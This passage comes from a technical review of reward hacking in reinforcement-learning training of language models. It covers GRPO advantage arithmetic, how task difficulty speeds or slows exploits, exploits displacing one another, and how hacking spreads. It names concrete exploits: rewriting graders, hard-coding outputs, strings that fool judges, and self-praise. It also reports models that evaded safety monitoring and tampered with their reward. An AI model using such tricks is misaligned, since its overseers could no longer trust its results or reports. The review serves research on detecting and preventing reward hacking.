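At the other extreme, the exploit may have no competition. On the hard problems in *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026), ordinary GRPO training produced a model that solved about 35% within 16 attempts. On the other problems, a group would usually contain no honest success, so a single accepted exploit would get the largest possible advantage. The paper's remedy is to start the model off with part of a worked solution, which makes some of these problems learnable. Starting this way should also give exploits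 some competition, although the paper is about honest learning.

Guessing on multiple-choice questions follows the same arithmetic. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, point out that a lone correct answer in a group of 16 gets an advantage of 3.87 whether the model reasoned or guessed. They argue that this teaches models to guess, but wrong guesses receive negative advantages, which also have to be counted. With four options, a random guess is right 25% of the time, so guessing has a positive average advantage only where the policy's other responses are right less often than that. Guessing should therefore become more common on questions where the model reasons poorly and eventually disappear from the others.

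The proposed fix gives every correct answer the same advantage, regardless of how many others in the group are correct. It raised a 0.5B model's average score by 4.5 points on benchmarks with a small set of possible answers but by only 0.2 points on open-ended ones, which is consistent with it reducing guessing. However, Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation and so inflates rare successes much less, scored no better than GRPO overall.

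### Exploitation only on hard prompts

Lyu and colleagues tested the effect of difficulty by training the same starting policies against the same judges on two sets of problems. The hard set contained problems the base model had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and the easy set contained those it had solved five to seven times. The base model's average accuracy was 16.6% on the hard set and 76.1% on the easy set.

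Twelve pairs of runs differed only in their problems, which were hard in one run and easy in the other. In seven pairs, the policy learned an exploit on the hard problems but not on the easy ones. The reverse never happened (p = 0.031 after correction for multiple tests). In the other five pairs, the policy learned no exploit in either run, but three of these pairs used xVerify, the judge that accepted almost no exploits. Excluding those three leaves nine pairs with judges that the policy could realistically fool, and in seven of them difficulty decided whether it learned an exploit.

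Early in training, the judges accepted 14.7% of the exploits on both easy and hard problems. However, they accepted far more responses overall on easy problems. In the first ten steps, the three vulnerable judges accepted 61–67% of all responses to easy problems and 19–23% of those to hard ones. An accepted exploit therefore had about 2.6 times as large an advantage on hard problems as on easy ones, according to the formula above.

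On easy problems, exploits stayed rare even at exposures of up to 9.4 rewarded uses per step, almost five times the lowest exposure that led to exploitation on hard problems. The line that Lyu and colleagues fitted to the hard-problem runs predicts that an exploit with an exposure of 9.4 would emerge at about step 28, but on easy problems it was still rare after 300 steps.

Besides the smaller advantage per reward, imperfect acceptance also hurts an exploit more on easy problems. The judge R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B accepted "{" and "Thought process:" on just over 60% of problems. That was about three times the average reward on hard problems but close to the average on easy ones, where the two exploits therefore had almost no advantage. An exploit with a 90% acceptance rate would still have gained on easy problems, but more slowly.

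Dividing by the standard deviation also isn't essential to the result. Without it, an accepted response would still have about twice the advantage on hard problems (0.77 to 0.81) as on easy ones (0.33 to 0.39). The division matters much more when successes are very rare.

The main weakness of the comparison is that the two sets also differ in the sources of their problems. The team found a similar gap in acceptance among problems from one source, but it did not train on single-source sets. The result doesn't conflict with Deng and colleagues' finding that presenting easy problems first makes hacking start earlier, since their runs used the same problems in a different order.

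### When an easy task speeds up the exploit

Prime Intellect found that a task the model has already solved can make an exploit take hold sooner. In these runs, each text had to satisfy a list of checks, and the secretly rewarded word was "silver". The total reward was

(1 − w) × task score + w × hidden score

where w is the weight of the hidden score. The prompts stayed the same, but the team changed which checks counted and how the task score combined them:

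| How the task was scored | Task score during training | Step at which half of responses contained "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| The response had to pass every check | stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest check counted | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Passing any one check was enough | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average of all checks | rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average of seven checks | rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

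The exploit spread fastest when the task was too hard for the model, a little more slowly when the model had already solved it, and slowest when the model could still improve. Prime Intellect attributes this to competition between gradients. While the task score is improving, it accounts for much of each update, but once the task score stops changing, only the hidden score is left to learn. Prime Intellect concludes that moderately difficult tasks protect best against the exploit.

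The table supports this only roughly. It gives one onset per setting, and the two settings where the model could improve differ by 19 steps, almost as much as the 20 steps between the fourth row and the first. The task score also improved more in the fourth row than in the fifth, by 0.28 against 0.18, so stronger competition should have delayed the exploit more there, but the exploit took hold sooner. Random variation could account for the gaps between 47, 51 and 58, since even the medians of repeated runs by Deng and colleagues differed by about a quarter, but the difference between 38 and 77 is harder to explain that way.

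The team also tried to block the exploit by adding a check that no word contained the letter "v", which appears in "silver", but this made the exploit spread more readily. So many common words contain a "v" that the check limited how high the task score could go. Once the score levelled off, the model began to exploit the hidden reward.

The check may also have failed to discourage the word because of how the reward is calculated. One of the team's prompts has nine checks, so with the new one each is worth a tenth of the task score. Adding "silver" lowers the reward by at most (1 − w)/10 and adds w, a net gain if w is above about 9%. If a response already contains "have" or "every", it has already failed the check, so adding "silver" brings no further penalty.

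### Exploits that replace the solution and exploits that add to it

Easy tasks suppressed exploits in one study and encouraged them in the other because the exploits earned rewards differently. A lone "{" replaces the solution and earns at most a reward of 1, the same as a correct answer, so a policy that already answers correctly gains nothing from it. Including the word "silver" alongside a solution raises the reward even when the response already passes every check.

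A group of eight in which one rollout uses the exploit shows the difference. In the last column, the exploit adds 0.1 and the task score has a weight of 0.9:

| Honest task | Advantage of an exploit that replaces the solution | Advantage of an exploit that adds a bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Out of reach: all seven others fail | +2.47 | +2.47 |
| Partly solved | +0.94 | about +0.48 |
| Solved: all seven others succeed | 0 | +2.47 |

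In the middle row, the replacing exploit competes with three honest successes and four failures. For the bonus, the row assumes that task scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, or 0.18 after weighting by 0.9. The bonus has a standard deviation of only 0.035, so GRPO divides it by a much larger number than it would if all the task scores were equal. In the bottom row, the seven honest solutions earn 0.9 and the one with the bonus earns 1.0. This small difference is the only one in the group, so GRPO scales it up to a full-sized advantage.

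*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proved a general version of this for very large groups. When a reward is the sum of several parts that vary independently, the correlation between one part and the advantage equals that part's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. In the partly solved case above, the correlation is 0.035 / 0.183, or 0.19, and it rises to 1 if the task score stops varying.

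They found the same effect when they trained models to translate English into Japanese with separate rewards for accuracy and readability. In their training curves, readability scores varied more than accuracy scores. Under GRPO, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. It did this by avoiding difficult Japanese words, and eventually it stopped writing Japanese at all. When asked to translate one English sentence, it produced a simpler English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability.

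Ichihara and colleagues' remedy is to standardise each reward separately before adding them up. In comparisons judged by GPT-4o-mini, the Llama model's translations then beat the untrained model's 68.8% of the time, up from 35.6% under GRPO. But the remedy could make exploitation worse if a rare behaviour can exploit one of the rewards. In the partly solved case, standardising the bonus separately would give the exploit its full advantage of 2.47 instead of 0.48. The remedy also requires the designers to know about the flawed part of the reward, and a bias hidden inside a single judge's score can't be standardised on its own.

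Learning also depends on how easy each part of the reward is to earn. *COPO* (2025) describes training with one reward for correct formatting and another for the correct answer. Formatting is much easier, so the model quickly learns it while neglecting its reasoning. All the responses in a group then earn the same reward, and learning stops.

This kind of competition depends on how the training method scales its updates. If the method only subtracts the group's average, the bonus in the example contributes 0.0875 to the advantage regardless of the task scores. However, Adam rescales the whole update, which may restore much of the competition.

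Many exploits of coding graders are substitutes for a correct solution, because rewriting a test earns no more reward than passing it. The risk that a model learns them is greatest on problems it can't yet solve. Flattery, length and favoured phrases usually add to the score a judge gives a good answer, so a model can still gain reward from them after it has mastered the task.

In Khalifa and colleagues' number game, the two models that learned to cheat without fine-tuning began cheating as the true reward levelled off, while the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B began as it fell. A plateau in honest learning may have helped the models learn the exploit, but the timing can't establish this, because cheating could itself make the true reward level off or fall when models rewrite the test instead of solving the puzzle.

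### Four biases in a rubric judge

Wang and colleagues studied exploits of the second type, which add to the score, in an environment they call CHERRL. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two tasks, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for answering health questions. One judge scored each response against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. A second judge checked for one particular feature, and the reward was

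clean score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

The four features were certain words, a tone of blessing or reassurance, self-praise, and a fixed format. Each feature had a separate run on each task. The rewarded wording differed between tasks. The model learned to repeat "empower" on VerInstruct and to end with phrases such as "feel free to ask" on HealthBench. The self-praise was a closing note claiming that the answer met every requirement.

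Six of the eight runs led to exploitation:

| Task | Rewarded feature | Onset (step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | tone | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | words | 91 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | format | 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct | tone | none | not reported |
| HealthBench | format | none | not reported |

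(The paper's summary table labels the run with an onset of 460 as the one that rewarded words. Its other tables consistently identify that run as self-praise and give 91 for words, so the label appears to be a mistake.)

The odds ratio measures whether the feature tends to appear in good answers, meaning those with a clean score above 0.5. It is the odds that a good answer contains the feature divided by the odds that a poor answer does. For example, if 20% of poor answers contained self-praise, an odds ratio of 0.53 would mean that about 12% of good answers did. Wang and colleagues calculated it from the first 60 steps of training, before any exploit had become established.

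They conclude that an exploit is learned sooner when it tends to accompany good work. This makes sense when the reward is a quality score plus a bonus for some feature. A feature that tends to appear in better answers earns both the bonus and a higher quality score, but if it tends to appear in worse answers, the lower quality score offsets part of the bonus. Similarly, when the team at ETH Zurich rewarded particular phrases in arithmetic answers, the less common phrases spread only if they tended to appear with correct answers.

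The evidence for the correlation is thin because it comes from only six runs, one for each setting. The rank correlation between odds ratio and onset is −0.83, just short of conventional significance (p = 0.058). Within each task the order is as predicted, but the two lowest odds ratios both belong to self-praise, so something else about self-praise could explain its late onset, such as a low propensity, which the paper does not report.

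Further runs with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0 weaken the case. Wang and colleagues write that exploits with lower odds ratios consistently took longer to appear at every bonus size, but their figures show otherwise:

| Size of bonus | Words on HealthBench: odds ratio, onset | Format on VerInstruct: odds ratio, onset |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.79, step 133 | 0.88, step 316 |
| 0.5 | 0.91, step 91 | 0.86, step 301 |
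| 1.0 | 0.87, step 70 | 0.95, step 262 |

With bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, the exploit with the lower odds ratio took hold first. When the odds ratios are calculated from the first 30 steps instead of the first 60, this holds for all three bonus sizes. The two exploits belong to different tasks, which may matter more than the small differences in their odds ratios. The results therefore support the weaker conclusion that a feature found mostly in poor answers takes longer to exploit, but that odds ratios close to 1 don't predict which exploit takes hold first.

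A larger bonus made the model learn the rewarded words sooner. They appeared in 20% of HealthBench responses by step 139 with a bonus of 0.3, by step 93 with 0.5 and by step 80 with 1.0. The format, however, reached 20% at about step 170 with every bonus and then took about 140 more steps to reach 30%. With the standard bonus, the rewarded words went from 20% to 60% in 18 steps.

Wang and colleagues blame the model's 66% success rate at producing the format on request. If a third of its attempts fail, a larger bonus for the successes won't help much. Competition could also contribute, because a rigid format may conflict with the specific instructions in VerInstruct. For example, an instruction that asks for a single paragraph would rule out the format, although one that asks for three sections would make it easy.

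Wang and colleagues suggest that the two runs showed no exploitation because the features are rare in those tasks, and that longer training might have changed this. They give no starting frequencies or odds ratios for these runs, so rarity and competition remain possible explanations for each.

An exploit that takes hold late can still do harm. Self-praise was the last exploit to take hold on both tasks, but it did the most damage. After ordinary training on VerInstruct, the model scored 33.3 on a separate test of instruction following. After training with the self-praise bonus, it scored 23.7, below its starting score of 31.7. On HealthBench, it scored 36.1 with the bonus, compared with 47.4 after ordinary training.

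### Difficulty also changes how often models cheat

Task difficulty affects how much reward an exploit earns relative to the rest of its group. Harder tasks can also make a model more likely to try exploits.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested 13 finished models on standard and hard versions of the same tasks, such as cleaning data or finding the cause of a fault in a log. The hard versions had more data, tighter limits and misleading files, but offered the same opportunities to cheat. A typical honest solution took 12 tool calls on the standard versions and 23 on the hard ones. All 13 models cheated more on the hard versions. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's cheating rate rose from 13.9% to 22.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 0% to 1.8%. The smaller increases are not statistically significant individually, so the evidence is their consistent direction.

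The benchmark also varied length by chaining up to seven tasks, each of which needed the results of the one before. Cheating rose sharply when chains reached five tasks. The benchmark paper attributes this to the fifth task being the first one graded on hidden data, so the model can no longer check its own work. Length alone may therefore matter less than whether the model can tell that its honest solution is good enough.

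Roth and colleagues found a similar effect in games. They set five levels of difficulty by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle, adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi and shuffling a sliding puzzle more thoroughly. Most of the five models they tested cheated more as the games became harder.

Neither study trained the models, so neither shows that difficulty speeds up the learning of exploits. But the two effects would multiply in training. If a hard task doubles the rate at which a model tries an exploit, and each accepted exploit has 2.7 times the advantage, the exploit initially gets more than five times the reinforcement. Some of the cheating in the number game began when o4-mini failed to find an answer and then rewrote the checker.

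The difficulty of the exploit matters as well as the difficulty of the task. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) describes training a model with a loophole, a hint that gives away the answer. When the hint was an expression the model had to calculate, such as 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12, the model took much longer to reach a high reward, though it eventually earned nearly the maximum in every case. The paper's hypothesis is that models hack when the loophole is easier to find than the solution. The experiment supports half of this, since it varied the difficulty of the exploit but not the task.

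A harder task can also make the exploit harder to carry out. Khalifa and colleagues tested their trained models on LeetCode problems, which are more difficult than those in HumanEval, and every model cheated less. They suggest that cheating successfully was harder on these problems.

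## How exploits block, replace and spread to one another

An exploit competes with other exploits and with honest solutions, and what a policy learns about one loophole changes how likely it is to use the others. Learning one behaviour can slow or reverse the learning of another, which is called interference, or speed it up, which is called transfer.

### Where interference and transfer come from

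Exploits interfere with one another partly because the probabilities of all the responses to a prompt must add up to 100%. Suppose two exploits each start at 2% and one grows to 80%. If everything else shrinks in proportion, the other exploit falls to about 0.4%.

Policy-gradient training then makes this loss worse, because the model learns only from responses sampled from its current policy. At 0.4%, the second exploit is rewarded a fifth as often as it was at 2%, so it is less likely to recover. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have this feedback loop, because its examples stay the same whatever the model does.

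The two exploits also depend on the same parameters, so an update that reinforces one of them changes the other directly. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, give a formula for this effect. When training updates the policy on a response y to a prompt x, the log-probability of another response y′ to a prompt x′ changes by approximately

η · A · K, where K = ∇ log π(y | x) · ∇ log π(y′ | x′)

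Here η is the learning rate and A is the advantage of y. K is the dot product of the two gradients, which measures how strongly the two responses depend on the same parameters in the same direction. Rewarding y makes y′ more likely if K is positive, which is transfer, and less likely if K is negative.

### Ray interference

Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, worked out what happens when negative interference combines with learning from one's own behaviour. In their smallest example, a policy faces two situations and chooses between two actions. Action 1 earns a reward only in the first situation, and action 2 only in the second. The chances of choosing correctly are

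J₁ = σ(θ₁ + θ₃) and J₂ = σ(θ₂ − θ₃)

where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^−u). Each situation has its own parameter, θ₁ or θ₂, but they share θ₃, which favours action 1 everywhere. Raising θ₃ therefore helps in the first situation and hurts in the second. Writing g for J(1 − J), the two success rates change under policy-gradient training at

dJ₁/dt = 2g₁² − g₁g₂
dJ₂/dt = 2g₂² − g₁g₂

Suppose the policy starts with success rates of 10% and 3%. Then g₁ is 0.09 and g₂ is 0.029. The first success rate grows at 0.0162 − 0.0026 = 0.0136, while the second changes at 0.0017 − 0.0026 = −0.0009. The second behaviour becomes rarer, even though it always earns a reward when the policy uses it in the right situation. When both behaviours are rare, this happens whenever the first is more than about twice as common as the second.

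In the equations, the weaker behaviour falls to about 0.12% before it starts to recover, and by then the stronger one has passed 99%. Under the 1/p law for plain policy-gradient training, climbing from 0.12% takes about 25 times as long as climbing from 3%. Total reward therefore rises, stays flat for a long time and then rises again.

Reversing one sign turns this interference into transfer. If θ₃ helped in both situations, as a general tendency to inspect the grader might help with two exploits, the second success rate would grow at 0.0017 + 0.0026 = 0.0043, about two and a half times as fast as without the first behaviour.

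When Schaul and colleagues extended the model to eight behaviours that all interfered with one another, the policy learned most of them one at a time, and each plateau lasted exponentially longer than the one before. Supervised learning on the same two-situation problem had the same interference but no plateaus.

In this model, the weaker behaviour eventually recovers because nothing else earns a reward in its situation. When two exploits work on the same prompts, however, a policy that already uses one on all of those prompts has little to gain from the other unless the grader accepts the other more often.

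### Evidence from language models

Experiments on mathematics problems suggest that ray interference also affects language models. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on one easy problem and one hard one. When the easy problem was closely related to the hard one, the model learned the hard one slightly faster at first, though it still needed many steps. When the easy problem was unrelated, the model learned the hard one much more slowly than from the hard problem alone. The related and unrelated problems were equally easy for the starting model, so difficulty can't explain the difference.

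The same thing happened with larger sets. Training on 256 hard problems plus 256 that the model solved about 30% of the time sped up early progress on the hard set, but performance there soon levelled off below what training on the hard set alone achieved.

Nguyen and colleagues measured interference during ordinary training on mathematics. They found that updates increasingly lowered the probability of correct solutions that the starting model had written for other problems. After about 300 steps, the model could solve fewer test problems within 256 attempts than the starting model could, although its accuracy with a single attempt kept rising.

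*The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) examined why models fail to learn some problems despite sampling correct answers, and found little interference. At the start of training, the gradients of correct and incorrect responses to the same hard problem were very similar rather than opposed, whether or not the model later learned the problem. This may be compatible with Nguyen and colleagues' finding that interference grew during training, since a measurement at the start could miss it. None of these studies tracked exploits.

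### One exploit usually fills the run

The judge experiments of Lyu and colleagues show interference between exploits more directly, because most of their policies could produce 14 different exploits. Of the 12 main runs where an exploit took hold, ten had only one onset and two had a second.

Many of the other exploits earned enough rewards at the start that one might have expected them to take hold too. On the hard problems, ten exploits never took hold despite having an exposure of at least 1.92, the lowest at which any exploit did. For nine of them, a more exposed exploit took hold in the same run. The tenth had an exposure of 2.74, the highest in its run, but no exploit took hold in that run.

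This pattern suggests, but doesn't prove, that the winners blocked the others. Some of the nine might have failed anyway, since an exposure just above 1.92 doesn't guarantee success. A better test is to remove the winner, which the team did in a few runs.

### When a second exploit takes over

The exploit that takes hold first is sometimes replaced by another. In four of the runs with only two planted exploits, the first to take hold was the one the judge accepted less often. In three of those four, the other exploit took hold 10, 20 and 130 steps later and had replaced the first by step 300. These later exploits had starting exposures of 0.89 to 1.46, below the level at which any exploit took hold first.

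The group average explains how this can happen. In two of the runs, the planted exploits were "{" and "Thought process:", and the judge accepted about 22% of the starting policy's responses overall. The table gives the expected advantage per use at the start and after "{" has filled nearly every group. The third row is a hypothetical exploit for comparison:

| Exploit | Acceptance rate | Advantage when the average is 22% | Advantage when the average is 69% |
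|---|---|---|---|
| "{" | 69% | +1.13 | 0 |
| "Thought process:" | 86% | +1.54 | +0.37 |
| Hypothetical exploit | 50% | +0.68 | −0.41 |

At the start, all three exploits gain from every use, so the one that the policy uses and the judge accepts most often collects rewards fastest. Once "{" dominates, it is compared only with itself and no longer has an advantage. Exploits with a lower acceptance rate than "{" then become less common, and only one with a higher rate can spread.

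The policy also has to keep producing it until then. In the fourth run, the judge accepted the claim about unnamed theorems more often than the winning assurance, but the policy had stopped producing it, so the claim did not replace the assurance.

A later exploit took hold in six runs, including two main runs and one in which a rule blocked another exploit. In all six, the judge accepted the later exploit more often than the earlier one, both in tests before training and between the two onsets. Six cases are few, but they fit the arithmetic well. A ranking by exposure therefore predicts the first exploit, but at the end of a long run a developer is more likely to find one that the grader accepts almost every time.

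### Closing one loophole

To see what patching a loophole does, Lyu and colleagues repeated four of their main runs with a rule that rejected one of the exploits. In two of these runs, they blocked the exploit that the judge accepted most often, which was not the one the policy had originally settled on. The policy settled on the same exploit as before. Fixing the judge's most obvious flaw would not have helped a developer here, because the policy was going to exploit a different one.

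In the other two runs, the team blocked the winning exploit. A different exploit took hold each time, only 10 steps later than the original winner in one run and 20 steps later in the other. They tested the policy every 10 steps, so these delays are one and two evaluations. Exposure correctly predicted the replacement in one run but wrongly predicted the fake system notice in the other.

These results support the idea that the winning exploits had been blocking others. But the team picked four runs in which exposure and acceptance rate predicted different winners, so the results can't show how often a patch would fail in general.

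How long a patch delays exploitation should depend on the exposure of the next exploit. If a patch removes an exploit with an exposure of 5 and the next one has an exposure of 2.5, the expected onset moves from about step 54 to about step 110, according to the line the team fitted to its main runs. If no remaining exploit has an exposure of about 2 or more, the policy might not learn any exploit within 300 steps, although none of the four runs tested this.

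*Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training agents in many environments, describes the same displacement in practice. After the developers closed off a project's version-control history, the hacks moved from there to the network. The report recommends that developers "close the property, not the symptom", which here would mean making sure the agent can't get the finished fix from anywhere, instead of blocking one place where it found it.

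An exploit can also survive a patch by taking a new form. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes simulations in which new rules closed loopholes as a model found them, in settings such as pharmaceutical patents and credit cards. Over 100 rounds in five settings, the highest scores mostly came early, but the model kept finding more loopholes. Later outputs often used the same underlying exploit, adapted to the wording of the patches.

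### Simulating how hacking spreads between problems

An exploit also has to spread from problem to problem, which is a form of transfer. *SimHack*, by Deng and colleagues, models this spread directly. The team collected 325 training runs of two Qwen3 models (0.6 and 4 billion parameters) under 33 combinations of settings. The runs produced more than 19 million rollouts and took about 9,000 GPU hours.

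The runs covered two loopholes. In 305 runs, the model could replace the grader's test function with its own, as in the LeetCode environment described earlier. In the rest, the prompt showed a few example tests and asked for the simplest possible code, and the model could earn the full reward by passing only those tests. Each run had only one loophole, so the two exploits never competed.

The simulator ignores the model's parameters and tracks only its behaviour. For each problem, it stores the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else, which the team estimated by sampling the starting model. It then repeats three steps:

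1. It picks the problems that the training schedule would use next and draws random outcomes for each from the stored probabilities.
2. It gives every correct answer or hack an advantage, calculated within its group in the same way as in GRPO.
3. It updates the probabilities for all the problems, including those that weren't in the batch.

For the third step, the simulator learns two lists of numbers for each problem and behaviour. One describes how strongly a rewarded outcome on that problem affects others, and the other describes how strongly outcomes elsewhere affect it. The main effect of a hack on problem j on the hack rate of problem i is roughly

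advantage × (sending list of j · receiving list of i)

This product plays the same role as η · A · K in the formula of Nguyen and colleagues, but the simulator estimates it from past runs, which avoids compute-intensive gradient calculations. If a batch adds 0.5 to the logit for hacking on a problem, a 1% hack rate on that problem rises to about 1.6%, even if the policy never attempted it. A second term in the update lets earlier changes grow or fade.

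Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the small model and used it to predict the larger model's onset under eight different settings. Its predictions of the median onset were off by 11.3% on average, less than half the error of predictions from five real runs with the same settings. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours in total, and a single run of the larger model took about 49.

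The average slightly understates both methods' errors because it includes one setting of the eight, a lower learning rate, where both had an error of exactly zero. Most likely no run reached the halfway mark in that setting, since the team recorded the final step as the onset in such cases. Without it, the simulator's error is 12.9%, still about half the other method's 26.9%. But the simulator was hardly better than the real runs at predicting unusually early onsets, which matter most to a developer who wants to stop in time.

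### What speeds up or delays the spread

Raising the number of rollouts per problem from 16 to 32 to 64 made hacking take over sooner. The team points out that extra rollouts make a rare hack more likely to appear. A rare success also gets a larger advantage in a larger group. By Davis and Recht's formula, going from 16 to 64 rollouts roughly doubles the weight on a rare success, from √15 to √63.

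The order of the problems also mattered. When easy problems came first, hacking took over early. The team suggests this happened because that order groups the hard problems late in training, when hacks already exist and correct answers are too rare to compete with them.

To find the safer orderings, the team designed several by hand, chose four that did well in the simulator and tested them in real training. The 96.6% delay is an average relative to four standard orderings. Before onset, the share of correct answers without hacking was also 4.7% higher in relative terms. But the standard orderings included the easy-first one and one that put the problems most prone to hacking first, so the gain over a random order may be smaller. Across all eight orderings, the simulated and real onsets had a rank correlation of 0.79.

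The second loophole shows that an exploit's frequency isn't enough to predict its success. At first, most programs that passed only the visible examples were honest but wrong attempts, and clear hard-coding was much rarer, yet hard-coding came to dominate. One plausible reason is that returning the expected outputs works wherever the prompt shows them, while each wrong program has its own bug, as in Zhang's experiment with incomplete test suites.

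The simulator can also identify the problems from which hacking spreads most. The top-ranked problem is to count the ways to colour a grid. The model's program returned the right answer for three particular grid sizes and 0 for everything else. The programs for the next two problems were crude shortcuts, such as returning the input unchanged. Developers could inspect problems like these before training, although the ranking comes from the simulator's fitted numbers, not from direct measurements of each problem's effect.

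### Predicting which exploit and predicting when

Deng and colleagues found that a policy's initial hacking rate doesn't determine when hacking takes over. Lyu and colleagues found that exposure, which depends on the initial rate, predicts the first exploit almost perfectly. These results are compatible because Lyu and colleagues compared exploits within a run, while Deng and colleagues compared runs with different models and settings.

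Suppose an exploit's onset is roughly a constant divided by its exposure. In the judge experiments, the constant was about 280 (e^5.64, from the fitted line), so two exploits with exposures of 4 and 2 would take hold at about steps 70 and 140 if nothing else interfered. If a lower learning rate doubled the constant, the onsets would become about 140 and 280. The exploit with an exposure of 4 would still come first, but it would take as long as the other did at the original learning rate.

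Settings shared by all exploits in a run therefore affect the timing much more than the order. Exposure also predicted the timing in the judge experiments, because the successful runs all used the same training settings and the same hard problems.

The starting models in Deng and colleagues' comparison may also have differed in how well they solved problems honestly and how readily their hacks carried over between problems. Either difference could delay onset in a model that hacks often at the start.

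The two questions aren't completely separate, because some settings affect some exploits more than others. Easier problems most disadvantage exploits with low acceptance rates, so changing the difficulty could change which exploit wins as well as the timing. Neither study tested this, because the judge experiments produced no exploitation on easy problems and each *SimHack* run had only one loophole.

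### From one kind of exploit to another

Learning one exploit can also make a model more likely to use others of a different kind. In 2025, Taylor and colleagues built *School of Reward Hacks*, a set of more than a thousand short, low-stakes tasks whose prompts describe a flawed method for grading the answer. In one task, the model writes a thank-you note, which is scored by counting phrases like "grateful". Many of the tasks don't involve computers. Models fine-tuned on answers that exploited the grading also hacked tasks they had not seen, including more realistic ones.

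*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, a later project, reports that models succeeded much more often at hacks that do serious harm after fine-tuning on hacks that do minor harm. Its 8,993 model-generated tasks vary in how much harm a hack does and whether there is any oversight. Each prompt includes the method for calculating the reward and enough information to work out whether a hack can succeed. When people checked a sample, 88% of the tasks meant to be hackable worked reliably, but only 64% of those meant to be unhackable did. The results depend mainly on the hackable tasks.

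In both projects, the models imitated examples of hacking. This can teach a model that hacking is the expected answer to a certain kind of prompt, especially when every prompt describes the grading. Reinforcement learning is a better test of whether a habit spreads by itself. In Khalifa and colleagues' number game, models that learned to rewrite a checker also hard-coded more answers on ordinary Python problems, which is some evidence that it does.

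In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026), how much hacking spread to new tasks depended on how similar they were to the training tasks. The researchers trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with reinforcement learning in coding environments with loopholes, then tested it on ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so that a model can pass only by hacking or writing special cases. The hack rate rose from 3% to 38% on the benchmark's short programming problems. It rose only slightly on the benchmark's tasks based on repairing real software, and on *School of Reward Hacks*, where the model already hacked often.

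Some of the team's models had first learned a set of rules that included never gaming an evaluation. They still learned to hack coding tasks, and adding a reward for following the rules did not reduce this. But they continued to hack less than the original model on *School of Reward Hacks*. The rules seem to have limited how far hacking spread without stopping the models from learning to hack where it was rewarded. EleutherAI's comparison of Qwen and GPT-OSS models also suggests that the effects of training on some exploits spread much further in some models than in others.

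Exploits can also spread between quite different kinds of task. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to game coding tests, and its rate of sycophancy (giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees) rose from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training on sycophancy raised the rate of gaming coding tests from 4.2% to 28.3%. In the coding-trained model, sycophancy rose faster once there was little more to gain from coding exploits. However, unlike ordinary training, this training also rewarded the model for avoiding a detector, which may have encouraged a more general habit of deception.

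Anthropic has reported the broadest spread so far. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of Anthropic's training environments that they knew to be hackable. In simulated tests, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade safety monitoring. The team describes it as seeking reward within the current episode, which is close to the kind of model Turner predicted ordinary reinforcement learning would not produce. They found no evidence, though, of self-preservation, sabotage of research or attempts to gain reward beyond the current episode.

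The Anthropic model was much larger than gpt-oss-20b and trained on a wide range of real environments instead of a narrower set of coding tasks. Either difference could explain why its hacking spread further. A model that learns only one trick can do well by repeating it, but a model that trains in 80 environments with different flaws gains more from learning to look for whatever the grader will accept. Training the same model on different numbers of environments would show how much the number matters.
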